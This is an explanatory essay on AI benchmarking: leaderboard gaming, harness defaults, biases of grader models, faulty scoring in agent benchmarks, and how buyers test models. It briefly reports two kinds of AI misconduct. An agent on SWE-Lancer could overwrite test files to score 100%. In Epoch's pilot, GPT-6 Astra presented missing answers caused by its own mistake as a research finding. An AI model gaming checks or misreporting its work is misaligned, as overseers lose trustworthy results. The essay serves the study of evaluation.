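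Access to the votes and prompts can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the same training would raise a score on the Arena itself. Still, the model got much better at one kind of test without getting much better in general.

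Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on people trusting it. LMArena denies giving large companies special treatment and says any provider may test as many versions as its capacity allows. It also promised that if a provider tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

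Cases elsewhere have been less ambiguous. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks, so a reader who assumed all the scores belonged to one model would have been wrong about what it could do.

### When the metric replaces the goal

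Developers in these contests presumably know that a high rank does not make a product good, but practitioners can lose sight of the difference even when they are not competing. Zhou and colleagues asked interviewees which qualities they wanted their systems to have, and some named a metric instead. One wanted a good text generator and had made sure that its perplexity matched the best published figure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of existing text. A model can do this well and still write text that is unhelpful or false. Someone who defines "good" as low perplexity can no longer ask whether perplexity is a good measure.

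The same thing can happen to a whole field when a benchmark has a broad name. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to treating a finite set of pictures or sentences as a test of "visual understanding" or "language understanding" in general. They argue that no fixed set of examples could support the conclusions people draw about general ability, though they don't deny that such benchmarks are useful.

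Eriksson and colleagues describe a medical model that identified collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the treatment for it, and the model had learned to spot the drain. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. The original score was badly misleading for untreated patients, who are the ones a hospital wants to find.

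Eriksson and colleagues also cite a comparison of medical benchmarks with the tasks that clinicians said they wanted AI to do. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the clinicians' needs, and the most urgently requested tasks had no benchmarks. This is direct evidence that a field's tests can differ from what its users want, but it doesn't show that habit is the cause, because medical data is also hard to get.

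### Why common tests are useful

Early AI research had few common tests. According to Lotfi and colleagues, from 1956 to 1987 researchers with competing theories of intelligence had no agreed way to settle their disputes, which contributed to cycles of hype and disappointment. Funders, above all DARPA, the US military's research agency, then pushed for measurable progress. Under what became known as the Common Task Framework, everyone worked on the same data, organisers held back part of it for testing, and a program scored the results.

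A common test could show that an admired approach was wrong. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 DARPA speech-recognition benchmark on which the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods. In 2012 a neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, an image-classification test, and many researchers moved to deep learning. Without a common test, supporters of each method could have kept choosing examples that suited them.

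Common tests also make results easier to check. If 34 releases report Terminal-Bench, an outsider can repeat one test and compare the result with 34 published claims. If each release used its own private test, the outsider could learn almost nothing about which model is better. Shared use helps people find errors too, as it did with the airline tasks whose official answers turned out to be wrong. Singh and colleagues could examine Chatbot Arena only because so many companies had entered the same contest and much of the data was public.

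Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, make a similar argument for the whole field. More and more organisations produce models, but influence over benchmarks remains highly concentrated. They estimate the concentration at 0.89, on a scale from 0 (all institutions have equal influence) to 1 (one institution has all of it). They see this concentration as a kind of infrastructure that lets people compare very different models but makes early choices hard to reverse. Their measure of influence combines citations with the "stars" programmers give to software they like, and they infer the benefits of concentration from the pattern without testing for them. Still, the argument is reasonable, and it implies that a more diverse set of tests would make models harder to compare.

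### What Moritz Hardt would repair

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, accepts most of the criticism of them but thinks they are worth saving. In October 2026 Quanta Magazine summed up his view of them as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He calls benchmarks the mistake that made machine learning. Statisticians recommend keeping test data locked away, but researchers put it online and competed on it for years, which should have made the results worthless.

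His essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems website, gives his explanation for why it worked. Scores do not carry over from one data set to another, even when the data sets are similar, but rankings largely do. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, also tended to do well on ImageNet. Researchers later built ImageNot, a data set as different from ImageNet as they could make it except in size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

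If Hardt is right, reusing one test did little harm to researchers who wanted to know which method was better. That is less reassuring for the benefits agency, which needs more than a ranking.

Hardt also argues that language models have broken some of the conditions that kept rankings stable. Researchers used to train every model on the same data, but developers now train on huge collections of text that outsiders can't inspect. One model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another, and may therefore score higher even if it is weaker. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific examples before testing, so that all of them are equally prepared.

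For the agency, this would mean training both models further on, say, 500 old letters with good replies and then comparing the models on new letters. The result would be very useful if the agency planned to train the model it bought in the same way, but if not, it would be testing a different version from the one it would use. An evaluator also needs permission to fine-tune each model, which not every developer gives.

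Benchmarks that combine many tasks are harder to repair. Turning several rankings into one is like counting votes, and no method is perfect. Suppose the agency ranks models by their average position on three tests. Model A beats model B on eligibility and deadlines but loses on appeals, so its positions are 1, 1 and 2, and it ranks first. Now the agency adds two weak models that come last on eligibility and deadlines but fall between B and A on appeals. Model A's positions become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while model B's stay at 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67. Model B now ranks first, although neither model has changed. Hardt writes that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way, and that rankings become more sensitive to such irrelevant changes as the tasks become more diverse.

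He has no full solution for this, or for testing models that know more than the people grading them. He wants researchers to work out when a benchmark's ranking can be trusted and for what purpose, which they never had to do while benchmarks seemed to work by themselves.

Better theory could make competition on a given test fairer, but someone still has to choose the test. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks this choice is now the harder problem, because developers know much more about how to raise a score than about how to create a meaningful benchmark for the best models. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving more publishing credit to work that starts from a real use, and Lotfi and colleagues want publication venues and long-term funding for work that can't be compared on existing benchmarks. Either incentive might persuade an academic to test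 something new, but would do little about companies that want to be first on a public leaderboard.

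## How software, automatic grading and cost steer the choice

Evaluators usually run tests on software that somebody else wrote, even if they have no interest in publishing or in rankings. An evaluation harness is a program that sends benchmark items to a model, collects the answers and scores them. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports more than two dozen harnesses. AISI created Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has Moonshot. The most widely used is probably the harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) describes this harness as the de facto standard for reproducible evaluation.

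### One run, step by step

Suppose the benefits agency has ten candidate models and wants to shorten the list before it tests any of them on letters. It picks GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each, because it comes ready to run. A staff member types one command, and the harness runs the questions and grades the answers.

The software first loads a particular version of the questions, with the answer options in a particular order. The loader used in *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) put the right answer first on all 679 questions from one benchmark unless another setting shuffled the options. This order would help a model that tends to choose the first option, but most of the 12 models in the study did worse with it.

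The harness then puts each question into a prompt template and sends it to the model. It also sends settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares the defaults in four software libraries for this one test:

| Library | What the prompt asks for | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's harness | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.0 (for models reached through an online service) |
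| OpenAI's simple-evals | Step-by-step reasoning, then a last line with "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | A final answer of A, B, C or D | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | A last line with "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |

All of these are reasonable, but a user who doesn't check gets whichever one the library's programmers chose.

More can go wrong while the model is answering. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes servers that silently cut off the end of a long prompt, so the model fails a question it never received in full. When Epoch AI tried several companies that host the same open models, some returned empty or incomplete answers.

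Next, the harness has to find the answer in the model's output. Some harnesses look for a phrase such as "Answer: B" or take the last capital letter. With the second rule, a model that correctly writes "The answer is B, not A" gets no credit. Models that reason in writing first make this harder, because the harness may pick up an option the model considered and rejected. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026) lists a setting, added in July 2025, that removes the reasoning before marking, but the user has to know about it. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the models' developers wrote their own harness partly because they thought open-source ones could miss correct answers in an unexpected format.

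Scoring is simple here because the harness only has to compare two letters, but it also needs a rule for questions that produced no answer. Suppose that 10 of model A's 32 failures on the agency's own test were time-outs. Its score is 84% if the harness counts these as wrong and 88% if it leaves them out. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for testing and training models, and none reported failed or skipped runs beside the score. In 31 of the 51 cases the paper classified, the software dropped failures without showing how many there were.

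### How much the defaults change a score

The best-known case dates from 2023, when users noticed that the MMLU score of Meta's LLaMA-65B was much lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the code. The benchmark's original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, which produced a score of 63.6%. EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full text of each answer, which produced 48.8%. LLaMA-65B ranked above Falcon-40B with the original code but below it with EleutherAI's. Volunteers then changed EleutherAI's code to match the original.

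Differences like this still occur. *dQwen3.5* (2026) retested other groups' models in a single harness. Dream-7B's developers had reported 57.9% on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, but the retest gave 44.5%. The two evaluation programs differed in how they had the model generate code or in how they cleaned it up afterwards. This was one of the two largest gaps in 18 comparisons, and the median gap was about two points.

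Parupudi measured the effect more systematically by giving 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 ways. These varied the order of the options, the prompt format, and whether the harness read the answer from generated text or from probabilities. One model, Gemma 4 31B, scored anywhere from 31% to 89%. It came first in two formats that labelled the options with letters, whatever their order, but Qwen3 14B always came first when the labels were digits. An agency could buy a different model because of a labelling choice it never noticed. The study doesn't separate wrong answers from answers the software couldn't read, so some of the swings probably come from formatting rather than a lack of knowledge. It also covers no leading commercial models.

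Newer reasoning models seem less sensitive to prompts and temperature on simple tests. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 198 questions. When Masters and colleagues re-marked saved outputs under different rules, scores on HumanEval and GPQA changed by one point or less. But on τ-bench, where agents deal with simulated customers, changing the marking rule moved scores by 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

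Agents also need a scaffold, which many papers call a harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. *AgentCompass* (2026) tested agents under a shared protocol and got results that differed from the official ones in both directions, with one score 8.7 points lower and another 15 points higher.

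Two other studies found that the choice of scaffold affected scores much less than the choice of model. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), the average effect of each scaffold was under one point, while the models' average scores spanned 27 points. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the range across models was 5.2 times the range across scaffolds. These ratios depend on how different the tested models are. A scaffold effect one-fifth the size of the gap between the best and worst models could still change which of two similar models scores higher.

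All this would matter less if developers ran rival models through the same software as their own. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on open models. In 8, the developers reran the rival models under one set-up, and in 22 they copied at least some of the rivals' scores from other reports.

### What a machine can mark

Automatic grading can also push evaluators towards testing abilities that machines can easily score, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warned in July 2026. It wants evaluators to decide whether to automate as a separate step in designing the test. It says automated scoring can be particularly useful as a baseline or first screen alongside periodic human review.

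A program can check whether a reply to a benefits letter contains the right deadline, but it can't easily check whether a worried reader would understand the reply. An agency that insists on automatic marking will probably test whether the deadline is right rather than whether the reply is easy to understand.

The tests that come with Inspect fit this pattern. UK AISI's *Inspect AI* page advertises more than 200 ready-made evaluations. An undated version of the catalogue, UK AISI's *Inspect Evals*, has about 20 tests under knowledge, about 20 under reasoning, 14 under coding and one under writing. None is about welfare benefits. Moonshot also comes with many public benchmarks, and EleutherAI's harness includes MMLU and GPQA. Inspect users need a separate package for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro, according to the November release of UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* (2026).

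The pattern has other possible explanations. Coding tests may be common because companies sell coding assistants. The catalogue also includes tests graded against written criteria instead of a fixed answer, though evaluators can automate those too by having another model do the marking.

### Marks from another model

A grader model receives the question, the reply and usually a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and then gives a mark or picks the better of two replies. Besides graders' preference for their own model family, El Filali and Bedar list biases toward the first of two replies, longer replies, and confident replies even when they are wrong. An evaluator can reduce the bias toward the first reply by swapping the order and averaging the results. The preference for length is harder to correct. If model A writes longer replies than model B, the grader may treat the extra length as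 better quality.

To find out whether a grader is good enough, the evaluator can compare its marks with human ones. Simple agreement can be misleading. If clerks judge 84% of model A's replies correct, a useless grader that passes everything will agree with them 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two graders, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

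The useless grader gets (0.84 − 0.84)/(1 − 0.84), which is 0.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected figure for agreement between graders. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so this share isn't an estimate for the whole field.

The survey also included a small test of model graders, in which three models repeated Caban's classification of the papers. The four raters agreed closely on whether a paper reported such a statistic (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but less on whether the statistic was suitable. Their estimates of how many papers fell short ranged from 61% to 84%. Models may therefore be much better at checking facts than at making judgements. Diddee and colleagues' AI judge, which had to rate relevance, showed a similar weakness.

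Even short factual answers can get different marks depending on the grading method. Masters and colleagues compared four ways of marking 5,064 answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. The marks differed for 274 answers (5%), and the total score varied by about four points between methods.

Grading errors can change a comparison even when the totals look right. Suppose the agency's grader accepts 95% of correct replies and 20% of wrong ones. It would score model A at 83% when its true accuracy is 84% (0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.20), and model B at its true 80%, so the gap would shrink from four points to three. To correct for this, the agency could have clerks mark a random sample of each model's replies, work out the grader's average error on that sample and subtract it from the grader's score for that model. Prediction-powered inference, which the Network suggests, is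 a more refined way to combine many cheap automatic marks with a few human ones.

Some tests also use a model to play the customer. Caban cites an experiment on τ-bench's retail tasks in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Agents scored lower with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, but higher on moderately difficult ones. They also did worse with speakers of African American English than with speakers of standard American English. An agency that tested only with simulated customers could miss failures that affect some of the people it serves.

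### Faulty scoring in agent benchmarks

A fixed scoring program doesn't have a grader model's biases, but it can be wrong in other ways. Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks for agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). In seven, the scoring could pass an agent that hadn't done the task or fail one that had. The tasks themselves were also faulty in seven of the ten, for example because an agent could find a shortcut or the task had become impossible.

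On τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are intentionally impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The scoring program passes the agent on these tasks if the database stays the same. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, which is more than an agent based on GPT-4o scored. On SWE-Lancer, a software engineering benchmark, an agent could replace the test files with its own and score 100% without solving anything. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, ran the code on too narrow a range of inputs and overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

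Faults can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, relied on live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and made one agent's score on that section 28 points too low.

These figures show how badly scoring can fail, but they don't measure the error in most published scores. Developers don't normally submit an agent that does nothing, and maintainers may have fixed some of the faults since 2025. However, popular benchmarks have the most users to notice mistakes, so scoring in obscure benchmarks could well be worse.

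The τ-bench fault illustrates the Network's concern. The benchmark was meant to test whether an agent would recognise a forbidden request and refuse it, but the program checked only whether the database had changed. A person reading the transcript would immediately see the difference between a refusal and silence. Zhu and colleagues also showed that such faults can be repaired when they fixed the scoring of CVE-Bench, a test of attacking websites, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points.

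### What a fixed budget buys

Running tests can be very cheap or very expensive. Masters and colleagues list a cost of $14.41 for running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on one project's coding tests. IBM Research describes EveryEvalEver, a shared database of benchmark results whose creators estimate that reproducing its contents would cost up to $370,000. That estimate excludes agent tests, reasoning models and repeated runs, which need far more computing. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating leading models rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year, as tasks get longer and models reason more.

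Cost affects how evaluators run tests. According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results, but Epoch saved money by using only four runs when it compared hosting companies. Expert time is also expensive. The 100 tasks in one coding benchmark in UK AISI's catalogue took more than 500 hours to construct.

The table shows roughly what the benefits agency could buy with $10,000. The prices, including $60 an hour for specialists, are invented, but the figure of five hours to write a task comes from that coding benchmark.

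| Use of the money | Cost of each | What $10,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers marked automatically | $0.05 | 200,000 answers |
| Attempts at a long agent task | $2 | 5,000 attempts |
| Replies marked by a benefits specialist | $10 (10 minutes) | 1,000 replies |
| New test tasks written by a specialist | $300 (5 hours) | 33 tasks |
| Caseworkers taking part in a trial | $240 (4 hours) | 41 people |

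Automatic marking lets the agency mark 200 times as many answers as a specialist could, but the agency doesn't need that many. With 1,000 marked answers, it could compare two models on 500 questions. That could be enough to detect a four-point gap if the models often miss the same questions, so human marking might be adequate for this purchase.

The trial would be much worse at detecting small differences. With about 20 caseworkers in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points, assuming a standard deviation of 15 points in the caseworkers' individual accuracy. But only the trial would measure whether the AI helps caseworkers give better answers.

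Costs multiply for an organisation that tests every new model. Human marking of 500 replies costs $5,000 per model, so marking a leaderboard of 50 models would cost $250,000, compared with $1,250 for automatic marking. Cost therefore probably pushes public leaderboards towards automatic marking much more than it pushes someone buying one system. El Filali and Bedar report that evaluators mainly use expert judgements to check cheaper methods, because experts are too slow and expensive for continuous testing.

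### Whether people choose the tests that are easiest to run

Strong evidence shows that defaults, marking rules and scaffolds change scores. The evidence that people choose a test because it is already installed is much weaker. Some practitioners told Zhou and colleagues in 2022 that availability guided their choices, but the survey doesn't show what they would have chosen if every test had been equally easy to run.

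The availability of software plausibly affects which evaluations people run. In a funding request on Manifund, the maintainers of *Inspect Evals* say that users would otherwise have to run unmaintained research code. They list AISI, CAISI and the independent evaluator METR among the collection's users. Availability should matter less to developers who write their own harnesses.

But tests can also be added to a harness because they are already popular. Allaire writes in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that the collection includes most of the benchmarks that leading developers commonly report. If a survey found that evaluators mostly use installed tests, it wouldn't show whether those tests were popular before they were installed.

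Researchers could study whether software affects which benchmarks evaluators choose by counting how many use a benchmark before and after a harness adds it, and comparing the change with that for similar benchmarks the harness adds later. They could also study what happens when a benchmark is removed. A copyright complaint took the data for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, offline, though its use might have fallen anyway as models improved. An experiment would be more convincing if it gave evaluators the same assignment, randomly varied which benchmarks were already installed on their computers, and recorded which ones they chose. Without such results, it is reasonable to suspect that software influences the choice, but the size of the effect is unknown.

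### What shared software gets right

Writing all the code from scratch to avoid the defaults would often make an evaluator's results worse. The Network recommends frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot because they reduce the risk of mistakes in custom code and make results easier to repeat. IBM Research reports that the EveryEvalEver team reran tests from Stanford's HELM harness and mostly got the official scores. Where the scores differed, the team could find the fault in the procedure.

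Shared code also spreads corrections. After volunteers fixed EleutherAI's MMLU test, everyone who installed the new version got the fix. But the code needs continuous maintenance. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), which draws on eight months of maintaining Inspect Evals, concludes that this work requires specialised infrastructure, statistical rigour and coordination among contributors.

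Shared code spreads mistakes just as widely, and repeating the test doesn't reveal them because every run has the same fault. People noticed LLaMA-65B's low score only because Meta had used different code. If everyone used one harness, results would be more repeatable, but such mistakes would be harder to notice. Running part of a test in a second harness is a fairly cheap way to look for them.

Evaluators also don't have to use the benchmarks that come with a harness. The agency can load its own 200 questions into Inspect, choose the prompt and the grader, and still use the built-in logs and error handling. This takes more work than running GPQA-Diamond, but it tests the model on benefits letters.

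## Choosing and deploying a model: what buyers and product teams need to know

The third part of Carro and colleagues' claim is that the tests evaluators choose may not give decision-makers the information they need. Several research groups have gathered some evidence on this by interviewing people who choose models or build products with them.

### Four questions and what a score contributes

Before buying a model, the benefits agency needs to know whether the model will do the task, how often and how badly it will fail, what it will cost, and how all this compares with the clerks' current work. A public benchmark score helps answer some of these questions much more than others.

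| The buyer's question | What a public benchmark score contributes |
|---|---|
| Will it do our task? | Good evidence if the benchmark's tasks closely resemble the buyer's. Otherwise it mainly shows which models are stronger in general. |
| How often will it fail? | The failure rate on the benchmark's tasks, which may be easier or harder than the buyer's |
| How badly will it fail? | Very little, because accuracy counts every error equally |
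| What will it cost? | Nothing by itself. Some leaderboards add a cost per task, but for their own tasks and without staff time. |
| Is it better than what we do now? | Very little, unless the benchmark includes results from people doing similar work |

### What benchmark users reported in 2024

In September 2024, for *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight in product development and three in policy. All used benchmarks to compare models, but they disagreed about how much a better score mattered.

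For the researchers, a benchmark result was usually enough. One said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy wanted more evidence before they relied on a model. A software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. A research scientist at another company got nervous when colleagues called a model ready based on benchmarks, since nobody could know how people would use it.

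Hardy and colleagues conclude that a low score can stop a model's deployment, but a high score doesn't guarantee it. This is reasonable because a model that can't answer simple questions about published benefit rules will almost certainly write bad letters, while one that can may still write bad letters for other reasons. But the interviews support the claim about high scores better than the claim about low ones. The participant who called a very poor score a "hammer blow" that could end a project worked in research. In product teams, a drop in the score seems to have led more often to debugging or a return to an earlier version.

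Benchmarks worked best for people building speech recognition, because the usual metric, the share of words a system gets wrong, is close to what their users care about. But a student working on medical AI found that multiple-choice questions did not reflect how models performed in clinical settings. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people.

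Some participants built their own tests, but even these were often not enough to settle an important decision. So a buyer can't assume a test is adequate just because it was built in-house.

The sample was small and mostly male, and Hardy and colleagues recruited many of the participants through their own networks. The interviews also show only how people said they made decisions, not whether the decisions were good.

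### What product teams do instead

More recent interviews suggest the same. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in fields such as healthcare, law and education between February and May 2025. Their organisations ranged from fewer than five people to more than 500, and most built products on models that other companies had trained. Some used public leaderboards to narrow down their choice of model. None ran a full suite of standard benchmarks to evaluate a product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for this purpose.

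Seventeen collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with experts in the field, such as lawyers who checked legal accuracy. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying out prompts and judging the answers by feel. These could be fairly systematic. A designer working on a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked herself whether each line sounded like a real person, and scored it in a very large spreadsheet. Thirteen used automated tests of some kind, but only three had an AI model do the grading.

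Seventeen of the 19 had evaluation results but did not know what to do about them, which is the "results-actionability gap" in the title. One team believed a user who found its chatbot patronising, but could not tell whether to change the prompt, the persona or the length of the replies. At another company, a practitioner asked what would happen if the product scored only 0.5 for "groundedness", or how far its answers rested on the customer's documents. She also asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores, and nobody answered.

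The team with the patronising chatbot needed to know why it was patronising, which is hard to work out when a product combines a model with prompts, a search system and many settings. Knowing the cause matters less to a buyer than to a developer, because a buyer who finds one assistant patronising can choose another. The company with the groundedness score instead needed to decide what score was acceptable, which it could have done before running the test.

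Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary response to unpredictable models, and that researchers should help teams make these checks more systematic instead of trying to replace them. This is plausible, since people notice things that no one thought to measure. But the interviews did not compare informally tested products with formally tested ones, so they can't show how well informal checks work. An informal approach isn't always a deliberate choice either, as one participant reported that some teams launch without evaluating at all.

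Small budgets don't fully explain these habits. Van der Maden and colleagues also describe a study of Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which test for problems such as bias, toxic language or harm to mental health. None of the five used published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. Several didn't know whether anyone used their published benchmarks, and one suspected that companies often publicise safety benchmarks for PR.

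Five interviews can't show how common this is. Safety is also harder to define than many abilities, so the developers' reasons may not apply to a coding test. But the developers knew how to run a benchmark, so their choice probably reflects doubts about what they would learn from one.

### When a high rank hides a weakness

A buyer who uses a leaderboard to narrow down the choice can still drop the wrong model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests into one score, its Intelligence Index. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on it, behind only Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The same article gives the model a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its highest reasoning effort. This is the share of guesses among the questions it didn't answer correctly:

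hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions it declined to answer)

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in factual accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but when it lacked an answer, it guessed more often than it said so. The 59% figure is not the share of all questions it got wrong.

The difference could matter a great deal to the benefits agency. Suppose model A answers 168 of the 200 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 32. It gives 19 wrong answers and passes 13 questions to a clerk. Model B answers 160 correctly and guesses on 10% of the other 40, so it gives 4 wrong answers and passes on 36. Model A has higher accuracy but gives nearly five times as many wrong answers. Model B is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about one and a half times as much harm as passing a question to a clerk, and it surely does when a family could miss a month's payment.

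The overall index barely reflects this. Accuracy on the factual test has a weight of 10% and avoiding guesses 5%. If the index simply adds up the weighted results, a model that cut its rate from 59% to 19% would gain two points, about the size of GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis also publishes the rate separately. The rate doesn't predict how often the agency's model would guess, because the test covers a broad range of topics and the agency's model would have the benefits handbook, but it is a good reason to check how often the model guesses about benefits.

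An overall score can also hide a weakness in the task a buyer cares about. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A company that wanted a programming assistant and looked only at the overall score would have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

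Different leaderboards can also have different winners. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks, though they considered it bad at software engineering. They left out industries such as government and real estate to focus on fields where they expected the most advanced models to matter most. That is reasonable for tracking progress at the frontier, but it makes the ranking much less useful to a government office choosing a model to answer letters.

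None of these scores measures what a model is like to work with. According to Mowshowitz, most user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative because the model, though it solves very hard problems, often misjudges what the user wants. This is his impression rather than a survey result, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

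### Epoch AI's test on its own work

One way to find out whether a model can do a job is to give it tasks from that job. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI did this with its own work, giving six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

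Epoch then graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over the task. At 65%, an employee's manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

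In November Epoch tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, including these two, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A buyer who saw only the index would know which models were strongest, but not that their work would still fail Epoch's checks.

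This measure is more useful to an employer than an ordinary benchmark score because its threshold has a practical meaning. It also led Epoch to drop one simple chart-making task from the test and partly automate that step, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do the task acceptably in one try.

The percentage itself is harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier criteria. It also doesn't show how long a person would need to fix the rest. A draft that fails on a third of the criteria might take ten minutes to repair or be quicker to redo from scratch, and a manager who wants to save time needs to know which. The October test also had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation.

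### A local test for the benefits agency

The agency should start by asking its clerks what a bad reply could do to the person who receives it. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise in a workshop for journalists. The 23 participants rated the importance of different tasks and values, then discussed how an AI system could violate a value such as accuracy and how they would test for it. They found it difficult to turn values into measurements and to balance the needs of different people in the newsroom. The agency has a narrower job, so it may manage with three categories: harmless errors, errors that cause delay, and errors that could cost someone money.

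With the $10,000 budget and the invented prices from earlier, the agency could then run this test:

1. The director writes down what each result would lead to. The agency will let a model send letters by itself only if errors that could cost someone money are clearly rarer than in the clerks' own replies. It will let a model draft letters for clerks to check if that saves time without adding serious errors. Otherwise it will buy neither.
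2. Staff draw 300 letters at random from last year's post, including appeals and letters in other languages, and remove the personal details. They tune the instructions on 40 other letters.
3. Models A and B each answer all 300 letters in the set-up the agency would buy, with access to the handbook. They may ask for missing information or pass a letter to a clerk.
4. The clerks' original replies, which are already on file, serve as the baseline.
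5. Benefits specialists mark all 900 replies in random order and in the same layout, without knowing who wrote them. This costs $9,000. The remaining $1,000 pays for a second opinion on 100 of them.

The results might look like this:

| Result for 300 letters | Model A | Model B | Clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reply | 246 (82%) | 231 (77%) | 252 (84%) |
| Passed to a clerk | 15 (5%) | 54 (18%) | – |
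| Harmless error or delay | 21 (7%) | 9 (3%) | 36 (12%) |
| Error that could cost someone money | 18 (6%) | 6 (2%) | 12 (4%) |

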